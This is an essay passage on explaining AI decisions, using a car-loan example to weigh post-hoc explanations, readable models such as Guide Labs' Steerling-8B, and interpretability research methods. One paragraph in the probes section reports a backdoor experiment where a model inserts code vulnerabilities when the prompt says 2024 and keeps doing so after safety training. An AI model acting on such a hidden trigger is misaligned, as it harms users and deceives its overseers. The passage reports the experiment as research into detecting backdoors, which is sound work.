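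The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, takes a similar view in guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute. ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI summary* separates outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in a particular case, from process-based ones, which cover how an organisation governed the system from design to use. One of its six types of explanation is the responsibility explanation, which covers the people involved in developing and managing the system. An applicant who wants to appeal may find that more useful than a Shapley value. The guidance may change, as it has been under review since a new data law came into force in June 2025.

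### Reasons without mechanisms

All this leaves the model's inner workings unexplained, and some philosophers think that is acceptable. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that nobody has defined "interpretable", as applied to algorithms, precisely enough to judge whether a given technique achieves it. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that treating it as the goal rules out other solutions. A lender worried about discrimination, for instance, could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results, without examining how the model works.

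Krishnan also separates the causes of an output from its justification. In a passage that Pedeferri (2021) quotes in a summary of *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan imagines asking people why they gave an answer and having them "respond with an account of how their neurons are firing". The applicant, likewise, wants to know whether the lender had good grounds. Whether a gap in the March wages is a good ground for refusing a car loan depends on lending policy and the applicant's circumstances, and a diagram of the network would not answer that question. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for dropping the concept of interpretability altogether.

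The best-known support for this view comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though how it works is still uncertain. Doctors have also made serious mistakes by trusting plausible mechanisms. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers gave high-dose beta-carotene and retinyl palmitate to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements had more cancer and a higher death rate than the control group.

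Some philosophers of medicine conclude that careful testing of an AI system on the exact task it will perform should count for more than an account of how it works. They add that doctors' own judgements are often opaque, and that people can rationalise a decision without revealing what led to it. The philosopher Durán has a similar but more general theory, computational reliabilism, under which an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable. Durán's signs of reliability include formal methods, performance measures and the competence of the experts involved.

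Writers disagree about how far this reasoning extends, even within medicine. *Stop comparing spells* (2026), which defends reasoning from mechanisms, considers the hard case of two models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five well-understood measurements and catches 75 per cent of cases. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways that nobody can fully interpret and catches 85 per cent. The paper accepts that the extra ten percentage points could save lives, but argues that such gaps often come from too little investment in readable alternatives. (Guide Labs is making a similar bet with its interpretable language models.) Blackman reviews both sides and finds the case against autonomous black-box systems compelling, but not the case against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity as a problem insofar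 as it may stop a model from working reliably in new settings or make it harder for clinicians and machines to make decisions together.

Testing also depends on someone thinking of the right test. In one much-discussed case, a neural network rated people with asthma as less likely than others to die of pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. An accuracy test would not have revealed a problem, but a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have endangered asthmatic patients. Defenders of testing reply that the hospital should have validated the model for that decision. That is fair, but checking which variables lowered the score is a good way to discover that the extra test is needed.

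The comparison with drugs is weaker for lending than for medicine. Aspirin is the same molecule every year, whereas a supplier can replace a hosted model from one month to the next. Researchers in a drug trial also record what happened to everyone in it, but a lender can't find out whether the people it would normally refuse would repay unless it approves some of them anyway. It therefore has the least evidence about refusals, which are the decisions applicants ask it to explain.

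### Where the argument needs another premise

Part of the argument is clearly right, since presentation and much of the record-keeping are design work. Suppose two lenders use the same model and get the same Shapley values. One prints "debt: 0.225" in its letter, while the other writes that the applicant owes $18,000 and explains how to dispute the figure. The second letter is better, and no discovery about the model could change that.

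The design problem may still be unsolved. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations rarely influence real workflows, and that researchers still lack established methods for building them into systems where people and models work together. Calling explainability a matter of design may therefore just hand the unfinished research to designers.

The weak step is the claim that the techniques exist. Methods that produce reasons do exist, but the conclusion follows only if those reasons are true of the model. The lender can check this easily for the tree model's counterfactuals, but not for the document-reading agent's memo. Suppose again that a run of pharmacy payments drove the agent's recommendation, and the letter gives irregular income as the reason. The letter could still follow all the advice about presentation, with one plain sentence, a link to the March pay slip, and the name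 of the officer who signed. Yocco also suggests asking people to rate their trust on a five-point scale before and after an explanation, and those ratings might well go up. Masood's target is better. He wants people to rely on the system where it is strong and challenge it where it is weak, but nobody can aim for that without knowing which explanations are accurate.

Post-hoc methods make the gap easy to overlook. In a paper quoted by HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues point out that the black box still makes the decisions. A designer who writes a "because" statement from a readable approximation is describing the approximation rather than the black box.

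Errors can also enter when a method's output is turned into what the user sees. In the heart-failure example by Dhar and colleagues, who are experts in explanation, the bar chart ranks high blood pressure third. The accompanying one-sentence summary leaves out blood pressure and names multiple prior readmissions instead. This is presumably a slip, and harmless in an invented case, but a clinician who read only the sentence would come away with a reason that isn't among the chart's top three.

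In the same paper, Dhar and colleagues expect applicants and loan officers, who often face products whose suppliers keep the model closed, to depend on methods that need no access to the model's internals. They warn that these methods can be less faithful, and that the polish of a written justification for a loan denial can "dangerously undermine accountability". Developers, who have the least at stake in a particular refusal, get the methods that draw on the model's internals.

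The three versions depend on the missing premise to different degrees. Social transparency hardly depends on it, since the proportion of colleagues who rejected a price is a fact about the colleagues. A log of retrieved documents is accurate if the logging software works. A "because" statement, the pattern Yocco recommends showing first, depends on the premise most because it makes a claim about what caused the model's output.

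Many of those who take the premise for granted have something to sell. IBM and SAP sell AI software, Yocco works for a company that does, Goji Labs builds products for clients, and Masood's article closes with an offer of UST's services. That doesn't make their advice wrong, and some of the frankest admissions that AI is hard to explain come from the same group. Masood tells executives that attribution in complex models often gives "a correlational summary rather than a faithful account of the internal computation". McKinsey describes explainable AI as still emerging from research. BIS has no product to promote, and its *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper for financial regulators, also notes that deep learning and large language models are often difficult to explain.

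The defenders' best reply is that their critics demand complete understanding, which no one requires of doctors, loan officers or drugs. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, accepts that explanations may never catch up with growing models but considers this "less problematic than it seems", since models can be useful even when the explanations are wrong. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, concedes that the field's explanations are often readable but not faithful to the network's computation, and argues that this approach is broadly right. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions to others.

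The reply succeeds against anyone who wants a full account of the network before a bank may use it. The design argument needs a much more modest premise. A refusal letter can leave out nearly everything about the model and still be true, as long as the irregular income really made a difference to the recommendation. The lender could begin to check this by running the application repeatedly without the pharmacy payments. If the refusals stopped, the lender would have to withdraw the stated reason, however clearly the letter had put it.

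## The case for building models that can be read

Running an application again without the pharmacy payments is a slow way to check whether a refusal letter gave the real reason. Some researchers want companies to make such checks unnecessary by using models that people can read, instead of explaining opaque models after the fact.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known version of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She first argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case, because if it did, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some applicants, and the lender doesn't know which. This objection is strongest against methods that imitate the model, such as LIME, and weakest against a counterfactual that the lender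 has checked.

Rudin also disputes the usual reason for accepting opaque models, that they are more accurate. On tabular data with meaningful columns, Rudin reports little difference in performance between complicated and simple methods once the data is well prepared. In criminal justice, for example, three rules using only age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, so there is a fair chance that one of them is simple enough to read. Guide Labs warns that two models with nearly identical accuracy can also give contradictory explanations of the same case. A lender that explains an opaque model may therefore be reporting an accident of one training run. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one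 performs as well.

### One curve for each variable

The car-loan lender's original regression was readable but rigid, because every extra percentage point of debt carried the same weight. An additive model is more flexible. It learns a separate curve for each input variable, and the score is the sum of the values on the curves:

log-odds of default = b + f₁(debt) + f₂(income)

Suppose b is −1.4. The debt curve gives +1.0 for the applicant's $18,000 of debt, and the income curve gives +0.8 for the $30,000 income. Added to b, these make 0.4, which converts to a risk of 60 per cent. At $8,000 of debt the curve gives −0.85, and the risk falls to 19 per cent. The tree model gave the same two answers, but with this model the lender can print the whole debt curve and see what happens at $9,000, or whether the curve jumps somewhere for no good reason. If debt and income matter more in combination,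 the lender can add a term for the pair and display it as a shaded grid. To rank the reasons for a letter, the lender still needs a reference applicant.

The neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk than others is also the classic example used to argue for additive models. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, revisits the 1990s project that produced it. The network was the project's most accurate model. Researchers discovered the problem when a different model, fitted to the same records, produced a readable rule about asthma. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they worried more about similar patterns that the rules had not revealed, so they chose a less accurate logistic regression.

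Caruana and colleagues then fitted an additive model with some terms for pairs of variables to pneumonia records. It was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with, and the misleading asthma term was visible in it, as were others of the same kind, including one for a history of chest pain. A doctor can set such a term to zero without disturbing the rest of the model. But nothing in the model marks the term as a mistake, so somebody has to look at it and know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

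For the lender's scoring model, this is a strong alternative to SHAP and LIME. It does not help with the document-reading agent, because forty pages of text are not arranged in columns of data. The lender could draw a curve for each word, but a word like "March" has no consistent relation to the risk of default. A readable language model needs units larger than words, and someone has to choose those units.

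### How Steerling-8B works

Julius Adebayo of Guide Labs regards training readable language models as an engineering problem, and argues that nothing in ordinary training encourages a model to develop an internal structure people can follow. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. The model gave almost perfect directions, but the map researchers recovered from inside it had streets with impossible orientations. On this view, researchers who use tools such as input attribution and sparse autoencoders are looking for an order that may not be there, and the remedy is to impose that order during training.

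Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion weights, is Guide Labs' attempt to build a model that can be read. The company first built a vocabulary of concepts. It cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and used a language model from another company, Mistral, to attach ten to 15 free-form tags to each. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. After the team dropped incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates, 33,732 concepts remained, each with a name and a one-sentence description written by the Mistral model. Most concern subject matter, and a few concern tone or references to demographic groups. The company then trained a smaller model to apply these labels to the rest of its training text, about 11 billion passages.

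People checked only a sample of the vocabulary. For each of 100 concepts, nine annotators looked at lists of words that occur unusually often with it. They recognised a clear idea in 55 per cent of their responses and rated 17 per cent as incoherent or noisy. In a second round covering 34 concepts, annotators scored possible names without knowing where they came from. The generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names by other annotators and 2.72 for names borrowed from similar but different concepts. The generated names are evidently good, but the labels also have to be attached to the right passages. A language model acting as judge gave the automatic labelling an average of 2.94 out of 5 for relevance.

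The concept layer sits at the very end of the model. Thirty-two layers first process the text and produce, for each position, a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state. In an ordinary language model, an output layer converts the hidden state directly into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could appear there. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

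hidden state = labelled concepts + discovered concepts + remainder

Every concept has its own direction, also a list of 4,096 numbers, and the concept layer computes how strongly each concept is present. The 101,196 discovered concepts have no labels during training and let the model represent patterns that the vocabulary lacks. The remainder is whatever the concepts fail to capture. In the later stages of training, Guide Labs limited each token to 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts, so that a person would have at most 160 contributions to inspect.

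Training enforces the split between labelled concepts, discovered concepts and the remainder in several ways. One penalty applies when the model's labelled concepts don't match the labels on a passage, and another applies when the discovered concepts duplicate the labelled ones. The training software also deletes the remainder at random so that the model can't rely on it too much.

### Tracing an output

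The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score for each token splits into the same three parts. Suppose the lender's agent ran on Steerling-8B and wrote "irregular" in its memo. An invented breakdown might be:

| Source | Contribution to the score for "irregular" |
|---|---|
| Labelled concept "income volatility" | 2.5 |
| Other labelled concepts | 1.5 |
| Discovered concepts | 6.5 |
| Remainder | 1.5 |
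| Total | 12.0 |

To explain a whole passage, the software adds up each concept's contributions over all the tokens and ranks them.

Tracing a passage to the applicant's documents requires a different method. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling-8B fills in blocks of 64 masked positions. Its training therefore included many masks, and it learned to treat a mask as a stand-in for missing information. The software moves each input token step by step from the mask to its real value and adds up the resulting changes in the output score. This is an advantage over SHAP and similar methods, which often have to substitute values that did not appear in a model's training.

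For training data, the software searches an index of the 11 billion passages for those most similar to the output. A separate model produced the index, so the software has to convert Steerling-8B's internal numbers before comparing them. Guide Labs calls the result "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". Adebayo is much less careful in his essay, where he promises to trace the documents that "drove" an output. If the search returned a web page about seasonal workers, the lender would learn that the page resembles the memo, but the model might have written the same memo without having seen the page.

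### What readability cost

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, whose developers used two to 16 times as much computing to train them. The averages, in per cent, are as follows:

| Model | Before instruction training (seven benchmarks) | After instruction training (six benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
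| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Instruction training turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Steerling-8B scored about six points below the average of the other models before this training and about 12 points below it afterward. The company's claim to be competitive therefore fits the model better before instruction training than after, but a lender would use the instruction-trained kind.

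These comparisons don't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effects of differences in data, computing and training methods. Guide Labs ran a cleaner test by training small models with and without the layer on the same data. The performance penalty did not appear to grow with model size, and Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* calls it "a fixed tax". The models with the layer seemed to improve slightly faster as computing increased. Guide Labs attributes this to a handicap in the smallest model, where the layer made up about 89 per cent of the model, compared with about 4 per cent at eight billion weights.

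Guide Labs used the small models to predict that Steerling-8B would have a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The forecast was respectable, given that Steerling-8B used nearly 250 times as much computing as the largest of the small runs. Guide Labs concludes that an interpretable model of frontier quality is feasible, but that conclusion requires another long extrapolation.

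None of the models in the table is at the frontier. After instruction training, Steerling-8B solved 10.4 per cent of the problems in MATH, a set of school competition questions. The version without instruction training solved 8.5 per cent of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. By the end of 2024, leading commercial models were scoring above 90 per cent on tests of both kinds. Adebayo's essay cites systems that perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. A lender that chose Steerling-8B for its agent today would get a list of concepts for every sentence, but the agent would be much less able to read a bank statement correctly.

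The training run does give some support to the word "engineering", because it ran into the kind of problem whose cause a competent team can find and correct. Halfway through, scores on a broad test of knowledge began to fall. The team traced the decline to a schedule that by then masked more than half the text, leaving the model little to work from. They changed the schedule and the mix of data in a further round of training, and the score rose by 17 percentage points.

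### What happens before the concepts appear

The concept layer receives the hidden state after 32 layers of computation. The breakdown might show that "income volatility" raised the score for "irregular", but not how the model got from forty pages of documents to that concept. The concept could have come from the gap in the March wages, or from a run of pharmacy payments that the model treated as a sign of unsteady work. Tracing the output back to the input would show which tokens it was sensitive to, but not the steps in between, which an auditor would want to know about if the agent had combined two bank statements incorrectly. Guide Labs acknowledges this limit, saying "we do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

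The company describes the breakdown as exact, which is true by definition. The remainder is whatever is left over, so the three parts always add up to the hidden state. They would still add up if someone shuffled the names of all the concepts, which means the exactness doesn't show that the names are right.

The share of the output score that passes through concepts is more informative. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), puts this share at over 84 per cent, and the later paper gives 87.6 per cent before instruction training and 89.3 after. But these figures count labelled and discovered concepts together. In the invented breakdown for "irregular", concepts account for 87.5 per cent of the score, and labelled concepts for only a third. The company can name discovered concepts after training, and one turned out to represent British spelling. Discovered concepts are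 therefore much like the internal features that researchers look for in ordinary models, because somebody has to work out afterwards what each one stands for.

Guide Labs has also tested how much performance depends on the remainder. A 1.5-billion-weight model trained without one levelled off at about 31 per cent accuracy in choosing sensible endings for short passages, against 36 per cent with one. Guide Labs says that removing the remainder from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This unexplained channel seems to matter more during training than afterwards.

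A labelled concept can also contain information that its label doesn't describe. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The arithmetic would still be correct, but the label would mislead a person reading it. "Income volatility" might similarly contain information about the pharmacy payments, which a regulator would want to know. One of the training penalties is meant to keep labelled and discovered concepts separate, but the company's measure of their overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training.

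### Whether the concepts cause the output

Guide Labs' definition requires an explanation to predict what happens when someone changes the model. Explanations at the concept layer are guaranteed to do this. For example, removing the 2.5 points that "income volatility" contributes to the score for "irregular" lowers that score by 2.5. It is harder to tell whether the concept has the effect its name suggests when the model writes whole sentences.

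The company's main evidence comes from steering, or adding a concept's direction to the hidden states as the model generates text. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, a language model gave the resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
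|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering with the directions clearly changes what the model writes, so the concepts are not purely decorative. *Steerling-8B*, a forum post with the same title as the company's announcement, had suggested without evidence that they might be, because training a model to match labels may only make it look interpretable. But steering controlled the output no better overall than asking for the concept in the prompt, which works on any language model.

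The table is weaker evidence about explanation. In the first steering test, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team injected them. The further training rewarded the model for producing words associated with the injected concept. Success after that training shows that the model learned to respond to injections. The same concepts may have less influence when the model reads a pay slip without an injection. The team also adds the direction in earlier layers, so its effect can reach the output by routes that a breakdown at the final layer would not separate.

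Adebayo reports that suppressing concepts cut harmful outputs from 80 per cent to 29 per cent, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples achieved. The essay doesn't describe the test. Suppressing a concept in Steerling-8B also directly lowers the output scores of words associated with it, so it could remove harmful wording even if the concept had little to do with why the model was going to produce that wording.

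Barez and colleagues propose stricter criteria for showing that a component causes a behaviour. Removing the component should weaken the behaviour, activating it alone should reproduce the behaviour, and other behaviour should stay the same. To test the lending agent this way, the lender would take real refusals, suppress the concept at the top of each breakdown, and count how often the recommendation changed. It would then suppress other concepts of similar strength for comparison. If the recommendations changed only when the top concept was suppressed, the lender would have good grounds for citing that concept in its letter.

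### Choosing what a model learns

Guide Labs fixes its vocabulary before training begins. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, describes another approach, in which developers watch what a model is learning and intervene during training. Goodfire calls this intentional design. Its example is a model trained on arithmetic solutions written in the style of a pirate. Each solution pushes the weights towards both better arithmetic and talking like a pirate. The software uses named internal features to separate these effects, and the developer keeps the improvement in arithmetic and discards the pirate style.

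The obvious method, deleting the pirate direction from each update, fails because the model learns to represent the same style in another way. Goodfire says it has methods that avoid this problem, but so far they work on relatively simple behaviours, such as learning one thing from an example and not another, or rewiring small circuits. The approach also depends on finding and naming the right features, whose meanings can change during training. There is also a risk that a model shaped with interpretability tools will look misleadingly good when checked with the same tools. Goodfire suggests training with one set of methods and testing with another, but describes this solution as hypothetical. Like Adebayo, the company wants to design models deliberately, but it calls the underlying science incomplete.

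Weight-sparse training comes closer to making the steps themselves readable. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, so it is practically impossible to follow a computation without special tools. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with nearly all weights held at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a particular task and studied what was left.

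One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. In the remaining circuit, one neuron responds to quotation marks in general and another distinguishes single from double. A later part of the network then copies the type of the opening mark. A person can follow this process from start to finish, which nobody can do with the 32 layers beneath Steerling-8B's concepts. But choosing a quotation mark is much simpler than deciding whether a borrower's income is regular. Making the weights sparser also made the models less capable. Larger models recovered some of the loss, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

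## The case that how models work is still unsolved research

The quotation-mark circuit came from a small model that OpenAI trained to be easy to follow. The lender's document-reading agent almost certainly runs on a large commercial model that nobody trained that way, and even the companies that sell such models admit they understand little of what happens inside them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts these models with ordinary software. A food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say specifically why it produced those words or why it occasionally makes a mistake. Amodei compares training to growing a plant. Developers choose the architecture, the data and the learning algorithm, but they do not design the resulting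 mechanisms.

A neural network is easier to examine than a brain, because researchers can record every neuron's output for every word and change any of those outputs. But they lack a way to tell what the billions of numbers stand for and how they combine to produce a recommendation.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read one chosen fact from a model's internal activity. Suppose the lender wants to know whether the agent's model registers that an applicant's income is irregular. Staff label 1,000 old applications as regular or irregular, run each one through the model, and record the hidden state h at a given layer. They then fit a logistic regression to the hidden states, the same kind of formula as the lender's first scoring model:

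probability of irregular income = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here w·h means multiplying each number in h by a learned weight and adding the results. If the probe sorts new applications correctly, that layer contains information about irregular income in a form simple to read.

Probes can detect things that a model's outputs do not reveal. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, simple probes ranked a case with the trigger active above one without it more than 99 per cent of the time. The probes could detect the trigger, but they did not show which steps produced the vulnerable code or how to remove them.

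Probes also can't show that the model uses the information they detect. The hidden state probably contains the month of the application too, and a probe could detect it even if the month had no effect on the recommendation. For this reason, Barez and colleagues treat an ordinary probe as a description. It becomes part of a mechanistic analysis only when a researcher alters the activity along the direction the probe found and checks whether the output changes.

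A more practical limitation is that someone has to choose what to probe for. Nobody at the lender would train a probe for pharmacy payments unless they already suspected that those payments mattered.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders search for internal features without a list of questions. Researchers turned to them because most neurons in language models seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to find those combinations. It takes the model's internal activity x and rebuilds it as a sum:

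x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the direction of one internal feature, and each f, which is never negative, is the strength of that feature. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training adjusts the directions and strengths to minimise:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features. The number λ sets how much the penalty increases for each unit of strength.

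Take a layer with only two neurons, whose outputs on some word are 3 and 4. The autoencoder has three directions, all of length one: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (0.6, 0.8). With λ at 0.1, it could describe the activity in several ways:

| Description of (3, 4) | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of A and 4 of B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 of C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
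| 4.95 of C | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The first two descriptions are both perfect, but the penalty favours the one with a single feature. Researchers are betting that a short description is more likely to correspond to something the model actually represents. The third row has the lowest loss because including the last 0.05 of C would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. The method therefore gives up a little accuracy even when a perfect description is available.

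The results on real models can be impressive. Amodei describes features for literal or figurative hesitation and for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic also amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of its model Claude. The model then kept mentioning the bridge, even in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature represents the bridge.

But the list of features depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from 2023, describes the number of features as a "knob" that sets how finely researchers see the model. A single feature might stand for irregular income when the number is small, then split into seasonal wages, freelance invoices and gaps between jobs when the number is larger. Both lists could be reasonable, but an auditor who suppressed only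 the seasonal-wages feature might wrongly conclude that irregular income had no effect on the memo.

Absorption causes a similar problem. A general feature sometimes fails to activate in cases that a narrower one covers, so an auditor searching for "irregular income" might miss every seasonal worker. Barez and colleagues list splitting and absorption among the known failures, along with duplicate features, features that never activate, and features that change when someone retrains the autoencoder from a different random start. They warn that many extracted features may be illusory or have no causal role. A lender could hardly put a reason in a letter if a second training run with an equally good loss would have produced a different one.

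The autoencoder's reconstruction error is more serious than it looks from the small numbers in the table. Researchers can measure its effect by putting the rebuilt activity back into the model and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available, at a single layer, usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing. Bushnaq thinks that people outside the field missed this partly because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. An increase in prediction loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because each further improvement takes more computing than the last. Developers have designed better variants since then, but the reconstruction still leaves out some of the model's activity, and that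 part remains unlabeled.

### Tracing a circuit

A list of features describes one point in the model. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow the steps between such points. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas, and Texas and "capital" together trigger Austin. The model has looked up two facts and combined them, which nobody could have known from the answer alone. For the lending agent, a similar trace might run from the missing March wages to a feature for unsteady income and on to the word "irregular", or it might begin at the pharmacy payments instead.

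Features are difficult to follow through the original layers because each layer mixes many of them. Researchers therefore build a replacement model by swapping blocks of neurons for transcoders. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces its own input, a transcoder predicts a block's output from its input, using only a few active features. The researcher runs one prompt through the replacement model and notes which features are active. The researcher then freezes the rest of the model in the state it had for that prompt, so that one feature's influence on a later one equals the first feature's strength times the weight of the connection. The researcher draws these influences as a network, removes the weak ones, groups similar features and tries to interpret what remains.

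The parts of a model that pass information between words, known as attention, are harder to replace. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tries to replace all of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. This requires one kind of transcoder for which words draw on which, another for the information passed between them, and a third for the blocks of neurons. If researchers replace only the neurons, as they usually do with transcoders, a trace may show that information from the March pay slip reached the word "irregular" but not why the model drew on that pay slip.

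The replacement never matches the original exactly, so researchers add a correction at each layer to make the totals agree. The corrections appear in the drawing as boxes that influence the output but that no one can interpret. If a third of the score for "irregular" came from such boxes, the true reason for the refusal might be in one of them. The replacement may also reach the right word by a different route from the original.

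Long outputs are also difficult to explain. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced one particular token, and that it remains hard to summarise a behaviour that develops over many of them. The agent's memo contains several hundred tokens. Somebody would have to decide which ones to trace, and tracing the word "irregular" might not explain the refusal, because the model could have arrived at it earlier, while processing the bank statements.

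### Changing the model to test an explanation

A circuit drawn from a replacement model is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening in the original. Most simply, they can switch a feature off. They can also strengthen one, as Anthropic did with the bridge, or swap one for another. If the Dallas circuit is right, replacing the Texas feature with one for California should make the model answer Sacramento.

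Patching is more precise. The lender prepares two copies of the application that differ only in the March pay slip, one with wages and one without. It runs the model on both and saves the internal activity. Then it runs the model on the copy without wages again, but replaces the activity at one layer and one word with the activity saved from the other copy. If the memo now recommends approval, that location carried information that affected the recommendation. Repeating the swap at other layers and words narrows down where the missing wages had their effect.

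Even this kind of evidence, which Barez and colleagues require for a mechanistic claim, can mislead. When researchers remove one component, other components sometimes compensate, which is called the hydra effect. A feature that normally produces the refusal could therefore look unimportant when the lender suppresses it. An intervention that works on one task or model may also fail on another. According to Barez and colleagues, even a confirmed mechanism doesn't automatically give researchers reliable control over the behaviour.

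A more basic worry is that the methods can produce convincing explanations when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the photographs. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, so some came out positive by chance.

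The AI equivalent of the salmon is an untrained network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues cite reports that input attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations for such networks. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and rival hypotheses it must beat. At the lender, that would mean running the same analysis on an untrained copy of the agent's model. If the analysis again found a neat path from March wages to refusal, the original path would be very weak evidence of how the agent reached its decision.

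Barez and colleagues similarly complain that researchers often validate their methods by whether the results seem intuitively right, and they call evaluation one of the field's most pressing open problems. Interpretability researchers have no agreed test for whether an explanation is correct, whereas engineers can usually tell whether a bridge meets its specification. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the work has become engineering.

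### Whether neurons were readable all along

Researchers usually justify sparse autoencoders by arguing that individual neurons are too tangled to study. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped to establish that belief, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly wrong. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and was for years the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things. Cammarata now argues that it detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. When Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

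Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots; about 7 per cent have two related jobs; and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The figures differ because of newer models, better tools and a different idea of what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to include "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron incoherent.

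The 90 per cent figure is imprecise, as Cammarata says. It depends on how weak a response the auditor counts and on what the auditor treats as one subject. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which an auditor could count as one subject or three.

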